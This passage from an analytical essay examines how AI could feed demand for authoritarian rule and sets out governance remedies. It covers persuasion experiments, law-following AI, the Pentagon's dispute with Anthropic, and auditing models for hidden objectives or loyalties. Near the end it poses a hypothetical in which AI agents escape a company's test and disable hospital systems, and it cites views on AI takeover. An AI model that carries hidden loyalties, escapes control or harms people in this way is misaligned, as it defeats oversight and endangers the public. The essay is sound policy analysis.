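The evidence that AI can change opinions is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The discussions in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

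The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours preparing, and earned more if they did well against the AI. They still lost:

| Persuader | Increase in agreement, compared with control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
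| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were saying false things.

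In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

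If a campaign persuaded one adult in ten to have such a conversation and nobody else changed their mind, average agreement in the country would be about 1.3 points higher at first and 0.2 points higher ten months later. Opponents could run the same kind of campaign, and people who are not paid may not argue with a chatbot for 15 minutes.

Changing someone's view of a policy is also easier than changing what they will accept from a ruler. Many people have never thought hard about a particular tax or transport proposal, so 37 new facts can make a difference. Most already know that prosecuting critical journalists is undemocratic, as Graham and Svolik found, but overlook it because they prefer the candidate's party. More facts about journalism would not change that preference.

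But in Guriev and Treisman's account, a ruler only has to convince people that he is competent, not that dictatorship is good. A long list of claims about growth and crime is well suited to that. He could also repeat the message far more often than the researchers did. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and whoever controls a popular chatbot can decide which positions it argues for.

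Rational citizens would allow for this, as they do in Egorov and Sonin's model when they know that the ruler controls the media. They may find that harder to do with a chatbot. In the surveys behind the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. People who treat a chatbot as independent of its owner may believe praise for a ruler that they would dismiss on state television.

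There is strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions on policy, but it does not show that AI can create support for authoritarian rule.

### Preferring an algorithm to a politician

Some surveys seem to show that many people would accept government by machine. The best-known figures come from IE University in Spain. Its 2019 survey of eight European countries, described in *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, found that about 25% preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. A later survey asked a different question, and 51% were in favour. Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?* describes the proposal as reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that would have access to respondents' data and maximise their interests.

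Many people would be glad to have fewer politicians, whatever replaced them. The question also assumed that the algorithm would serve the respondent, which a sensible person would doubt. The second survey covered 11 countries and the first covered eight, so the two results do not show that support doubled. Opinion also varied between countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of people in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed the idea.

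The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in decisions about AI, asked more detailed questions in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Of these, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be made, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them and 8.4% wanted another person to. About half wanted an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. 65.8% said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. The participants were internet users and mostly under 35, so the results do not represent the world's population, but young people online should be among the most receptive to government by AI.

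These answers look more like distrust of politicians than submission. If people had wanted relief from the burden of deciding, as Fromm supposed, they would have chosen an AI or a person to decide for them, and hardly anyone did. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% of participants in the Global Dialogues trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials. According to TechCentral, Diego Rubio of IE University also thought the 2019 result probably reflected growing mistrust of politicians. The answers also fit a wish for competence, since people wanted AI to explain the issues to them.

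More worryingly, 28% of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* thought that an AI system that worked out a better outcome should be able to overrule existing rules or the people in authority. The question resembles the survey questions about leaders who bend the rules to get things done. Some participants may have been thinking of a navigation app that ignores a badly placed road sign, but others may have meant that good results matter more than legal limits.

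People with authoritarian attitudes may care more about who uses AI than about the technology itself. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites research in which such people were much more favourable to AI surveillance but had mixed feelings about AI in general. If so, the greater danger is that a ruler will use an algorithm to make his own decisions look impartial, rather than that people will submit to the algorithm itself. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system as minister for public procurement and promised that it would end corruption in government contracts. Albanians who distrust politicians may welcome this, but a politician still chose the system and can replace it.

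Relying on AI might also leave citizens feeling less powerful. In an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about AI benefiting routine government work trusted the government more than those who read about work done only by people. But reading about AI in government also weakened their sense of control. Compensatory control theory predicts that people who feel less in control will turn to authority, though the evidence for it is mixed so far.

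### How AI could lower the demand

The same abilities could make authoritarian rule less attractive. A chatbot that can supply dozens of claims in a few minutes could tell people what a censored newspaper leaves out. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that dialogues with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, so AI can correct false beliefs as well as create them. Correcting them would weaken rulers who are popular only because people are misinformed. But the students in Beijing who had free access to foreign news mostly ignored it, and someone who never asks an honest chatbot about his government will learn little from it.

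AI might also help people who disagree find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments in which groups discussed British political questions and an AI model wrote statements meant to express their shared views. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. If people want dominant leaders partly because they distrust their fellow citizens, such discussions could reduce that demand. But small groups of volunteers are easier to reconcile than rival parties. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* also describes a concern raised at a workshop on AI and democracy that an AI moderator has real power over the result, because it chooses what to ask and how to report what people said.

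Nearly half of the participants in the ninth Global Dialogue said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in their community was that their view would change nothing. About 77% said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what the decision would mean for their household. People who say this might still not take part, and better information will not help much if officials still ignore what people tell them.

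Finally, AI could make people richer. Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues found that democracies gain support when they perform well, so an elected government that used AI to improve hospitals and raise incomes might strengthen its citizens' attachment to democracy. But dictators can take credit for prosperity too, so on the bargain account, AI would increase support for whichever kind of government was in power when living standards rose. Working with AI also does not necessarily make people feel threatened. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults in which using generative AI did not increase participants' sense that their jobs were at risk. They became more positive about the technology and placed themselves further to the left.

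### An experiment on AI and unchecked rule

McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) says that Baccini's team plans to study how voters react to job losses as new AI technologies emerge. A useful version of that study would vary who is blamed. Some participants would read that an American company's AI had replaced the workers, others that a Chinese company's AI had, and others that nobody in particular was responsible. Everyone would then choose between two candidates offering the same help to the workers, one of whom would ignore court rulings that got in the way. This would help distinguish voters who want government action from those who want a ruler without checks.

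If people turn to the lawless candidate wherever the AI comes from, the fear account gains support. If they do so only when the company is Chinese, resentment of a rival group would explain it better. The researchers could test the bargain account by telling some participants that the lawless candidate was more likely to save the jobs. If none of this changed how people voted, politicians would have little to gain from promising to break the law to help workers displaced by AI.

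Persuasion needs a different test, because the effect of one conversation about a policy is weak evidence of what months of contact with a trusted chatbot would do. Researchers could not ethically spend months persuading people to give up democracy. They could instead have the chatbot defend the independence of the courts, then measure whether its users became less willing to vote for a candidate from their own party who attacked the judges.

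## What the theories imply for governance

If fear makes people accept unchecked rulers, governments should try to make life more secure. If small groups take power whatever the public wants, dividing control of the army matters more. A country could do both, but some of the remedies based on the four explanations conflict, and AI makes those conflicts harder to avoid.

### Remedies that interfere with one another

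The fear account supports unemployment insurance, retraining and other protection against sudden loss. These policies have obvious benefits, but there is little evidence that they would reduce demand for strongmen. In Baccini and colleagues' experiment, losing jobs to technology did not make authoritarian leaders more attractive.

Income support can also give a ruler something to withhold from his opponents. The organisational account therefore suggests paying everyone from a fund he cannot easily control, though such protection is difficult in practice. Alaska has shared its oil fund's earnings with residents since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and the state supreme court upheld the veto.

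The dominance account supports limits on who can gain control and how long they can keep it. A term limit works without anyone having to judge which candidates love power. But a president who is about to leave office has less reason to keep his promises, just as Olson's ruler has less reason to spare the orchard if he expects to fall. The president's party can restrain him somewhat if it wants to win the next election and is able to control him.

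On the bargain account, people need commitments that a ruler cannot revoke. In Norway, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and another must pass it after an election, so voters can object. El Salvador had a similar rule until January 2025, when legislators finished repealing it by the required procedure. Six months later, they abolished term limits without waiting for an election. A rule that nobody could repeal would have prevented this, but it would also prevent a country from correcting its mistakes.

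The organisational account implies that armed force, information and important posts should be divided among people who answer to different bodies. Dictators also divide their forces. Saudi kings, for example, have long kept a national guard separate from the regular army, partly so that neither could easily overthrow them. Division therefore protects the public only if the ruler does not command all the parts. It can also make a government too slow to deal with a crisis, and in Neerdaels and colleagues' research, reading about a country with ineffective leaders made people favour authoritarian leaders more.

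### Emergency powers

In an emergency people are frightened, and the government has a respectable reason to act without the courts or the legislature. About nine in ten national constitutions now provide for such emergency powers. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a democracy with a 4% risk of decline would have a 7% risk under an emergency. The estimate also depends on the analysis, since an earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%.

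The earlier title reflects a problem with interpreting the result. An emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble, and may also make that trouble worse. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The emergency made this much easier, but Turkish democracy had already been declining for years.

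Good Authority also reports that democracy collapsed in 86% of cases where a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency. The rate for all declines is almost as high, since Nord and Lindberg's figures for the period since 1994 imply that about 82% ended in breakdown. The two counts use different periods and definitions, but they suggest that emergencies may do more to start a decline than to turn it into a breakdown.

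Constitutional rules might make emergencies safer. Bjørnskov and Voigt grade constitutions on how easily an executive can declare an emergency and how much extra power he then receives. Where declaring an emergency is easier, they find more emergencies after natural disasters but no more during political turmoil, when a ruler has the most to gain. Rulers also ignore the rules, and 115 of 853 declarations around the world were unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common during political turmoil than after natural disasters.

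It is also unclear whether extra emergency powers save lives. In natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, more people died, for a given number affected, in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. This was true whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the powers themselves probably did not cause the additional deaths. Countries with such constitutions may govern badly in other ways.

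The share of constitutions that limit how long a state of emergency can last and require the legislature to approve any extension rose from about 19% in 1979 to 36% in 2017. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority for each extension, so that a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency. This would help in a divided legislature but do little in El Salvador, where Bukele's party holds 90% of the seats.

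South Korea's National Assembly was able to end martial law in 2024 because enough of its members could meet to vote. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the assembly. Within about three hours, 190 of its 300 members had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, and the constitution required Yoon to comply. The vote was possible partly because many soldiers were reluctant to use force, whereas machines that obeyed the president might have kept the members out.

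### Several suppliers, inspections and wider access

Most proposals for stopping a would-be ruler from using AI follow the organisational account, because they divide control instead of trying to change what the public wants. Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with systems from several independent companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one cannot spread through the whole force. It also recommends dividing command, so that no single person could direct enough machines to stage a coup.

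Using several suppliers can make refusal less effective, though. Suppose three companies supply AI, and each system has an 80% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. If the president needs only one of them to comply, his chance of success is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 20% if he had a single supplier. If he needs all three, his chance is 0.2³, or less than 1%. Several suppliers therefore make it harder for a president to misuse AI only if each controls something the others cannot replace, but then any one of them could also block a lawful operation.

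Forethought wants independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. The company would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal any later tampering. Some evidence suggests that such inspections can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed.

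The main objection is that this test was too easy. A company leader with far better AI than the auditors could hide a loyalty much more carefully, or refuse them access. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but replies that doing so would alert other people and that many potential usurpers would act only if an easy chance arose. The second point is plausible if, as the experiments on power suggest, many people will give up a little for power. The safeguards offer less protection against someone already willing to risk prison.

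Wider access to advanced AI would help a ruler's opponents check his claims and organise against a power grab, but it would also give criminals and terrorists the same abilities. For systems too dangerous to release, Forethought suggests a compromise in which many of the developer's staff, outside auditors, officials and legislators from all the major parties get access. Each additional user makes exclusive control less likely, but also increases the risk of theft.

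### AI that refuses to help

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when users tell them to break it, much as a soldier can refuse an illegal order. The law would place duties on the agents without giving them the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points out that Spanish law already has a comparable category for organisations, and examines whether developers can reliably build such agents. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before an agent receives any government power, somebody should verify that it will refuse orders to break the law.

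The proposal is based on the idea that rulers need obedient enforcers, and it would make machines refuse some orders, as human enforcers sometimes do. Its supporters prefer law to morality as the standard because law comes from a known set of texts and courts can settle disputes about what it means, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains. The proposal would also prevent some abuses, whereas courts usually act after the damage is done.

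The most serious objection to law-following AI is that laws can be monstrous. A reader commenting on *Law-Following AI 3* wrote that under the Nazis such an AI would have handed over any Jews it found. Supporters can reply that an agent forbidden to break the law doesn't have to carry out every lawful order, so developers could add other grounds for refusal. But some laws require people to help the authorities, and a ruler who controls the legislature and the courts can pass more.

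Law-following AI is therefore better protection against a coup than against an elected leader who changes the law first. When El Salvador's new constitutional judges ruled that Bukele could run again, an AI agent that accepted the courts' authority would have had to treat his candidacy as legal. Even so, a leader who has to change the law before he can use his AI agents must do it openly, which gives his opponents some warning.

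*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values that Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models. Anthropic published it in January 2026. According to one passage, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair and open, and whether elections, courts and the press can still hold the people involved to account. Claude could therefore refuse to help with something authoritarian even if it was legal.

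The objection is that built-in refusal gives power to the developer. Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, trains the model and can change both. An article in Lawfare argues that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that Anthropic's does not set out to do this. On the bargain account, a promise that its author can rewrite gives little assurance. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, because nobody knows enough yet to get it right.

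The document also leaves hard cases open. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* notes that it is very unclear what Claude should do when the people instructing it have no right to, for example because they have stolen the model. A written aim also doesn't show that a model will refuse a real order, particularly one with a convincing official excuse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

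In 2026 the question of who may limit a government's use of AI reached the American courts. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March. The designation allows the Pentagon to bar Anthropic's products from military contracts.

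Hegseth issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal court in California rejected one as invalid and as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

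The Washington judges gave weight to two incidents. Claude would not answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. It had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model it supplied once the model was in use. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

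This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants AI to refuse illegal orders, because a department could use it against any supplier whose model might refuse one, even though the court was not considering an illegal order. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could promise safeguards if the department could punish companies for safeguards it disliked. But an elected government has a strong case for not letting a private company decide which lawful operations go ahead, because voters can't remove the company's managers.

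In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

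### What the current rules cover

Other rules mostly address the safety of AI products rather than who controls them. The EU AI Act restricts some uses of AI by police and governments, but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Act's duties for high-risk uses, which include many in policing and the courts, will not apply until December 2027. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

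The White House accord of September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing. That month, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

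| Rule or promise | Whom it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU, apart from exempt military and security uses | EU and national authorities |
| California and New York laws | Large AI developers | State authorities |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nobody, in law |
| Pledges on outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nobody, in law |
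| *Claude's Constitution* | Anthropic's general-access models | Anthropic |

None of the measures in this table would stop a president from ordering military AI that obeyed him alone. Outside evaluators might notice a company trying to build it if the company let them see the work, but they would also need to be free to report it. A legislature could reduce this risk by refusing to pay for any military system that one person could command without someone else's approval.

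### When a government asks for sole control

Suppose AI agents escape from a company's test and disable hospital systems in several cities, and patients die. The president asks the legislature to place the country's leading AI systems under a new office that reports only to him. The arrangement will last 90 days, but he can renew it.

There is a serious safety case for agreeing. Companies that are racing one another may cut corners. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 2% chance per year of a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A single, equally careful project would have a 2% chance, and without domestic rivals it could go more slowly. It would also have fewer copies of dangerous models to protect from thieves. 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, but it ranks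 a takeover by AI itself as more pressing. It also lists the possibility that concentrated control could reduce other AI risks as an argument against its own position.

On these invented figures, sole control would reduce the chance of an accident by 7.6 percentage points. It would be worth having unless it increased the chance of an equally bad abuse of power by more than that. But the reduction would be smaller if rival countries kept racing, or if the office made more mistakes because no outsider could check its work.

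On the fear account, legislators would be voting while the public was frightened, and the president would then have a reason to keep people frightened. El Salvador's temporary emergency has lasted for years through monthly renewals. The law could let an emergency lapse unless legislators voted to extend it after hearing from experts outside the new office.

If the dominance account is right, the office would attract people who wanted to run it. If the president blamed a foreign rival for the deaths, public anger might make a forceful leader more appealing. Fixed terms for the head of the office would help, especially if the president could not choose their successor.

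The bargain account raises the problem of getting the systems back from the president. The engineers and soldiers who might have forced him to return them would matter less once he controlled the best AI. So before he received the systems, legislators would need to settle how and when they would return to their owners. Even then, enforcing those terms would depend on courts he could not replace at will.

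On the organisational account, the president might not need public support once one office controlled the best AI. The government might also have formal control without really being in charge. 80,000 Hours imagines a scenario in which one company gets three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all American AI. The company also supplies the AI that advises the council and manages its security, and its executives gradually get their way on everything important.

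One response would be to separate the power to stop AI systems from the power to use them. Much of the safety case is about preventing dangerous training and securing models against theft. An inspector could have authority to order a pause, while the government would need approval from the legislature and a court to use the systems for a new purpose. This would fit Forethought's advice to avoid centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, and to design any central project so that nobody could use it for a coup.

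The separation would be hard to maintain if agents were still attacking hospitals, since defenders might need the most capable systems within hours. The power to stop AI is also dangerous in itself, because a week before an election, a president could use it to shut down the system his opponents relied on. A pause should therefore apply to every company with a comparable system and lapse within days unless a court confirms it.
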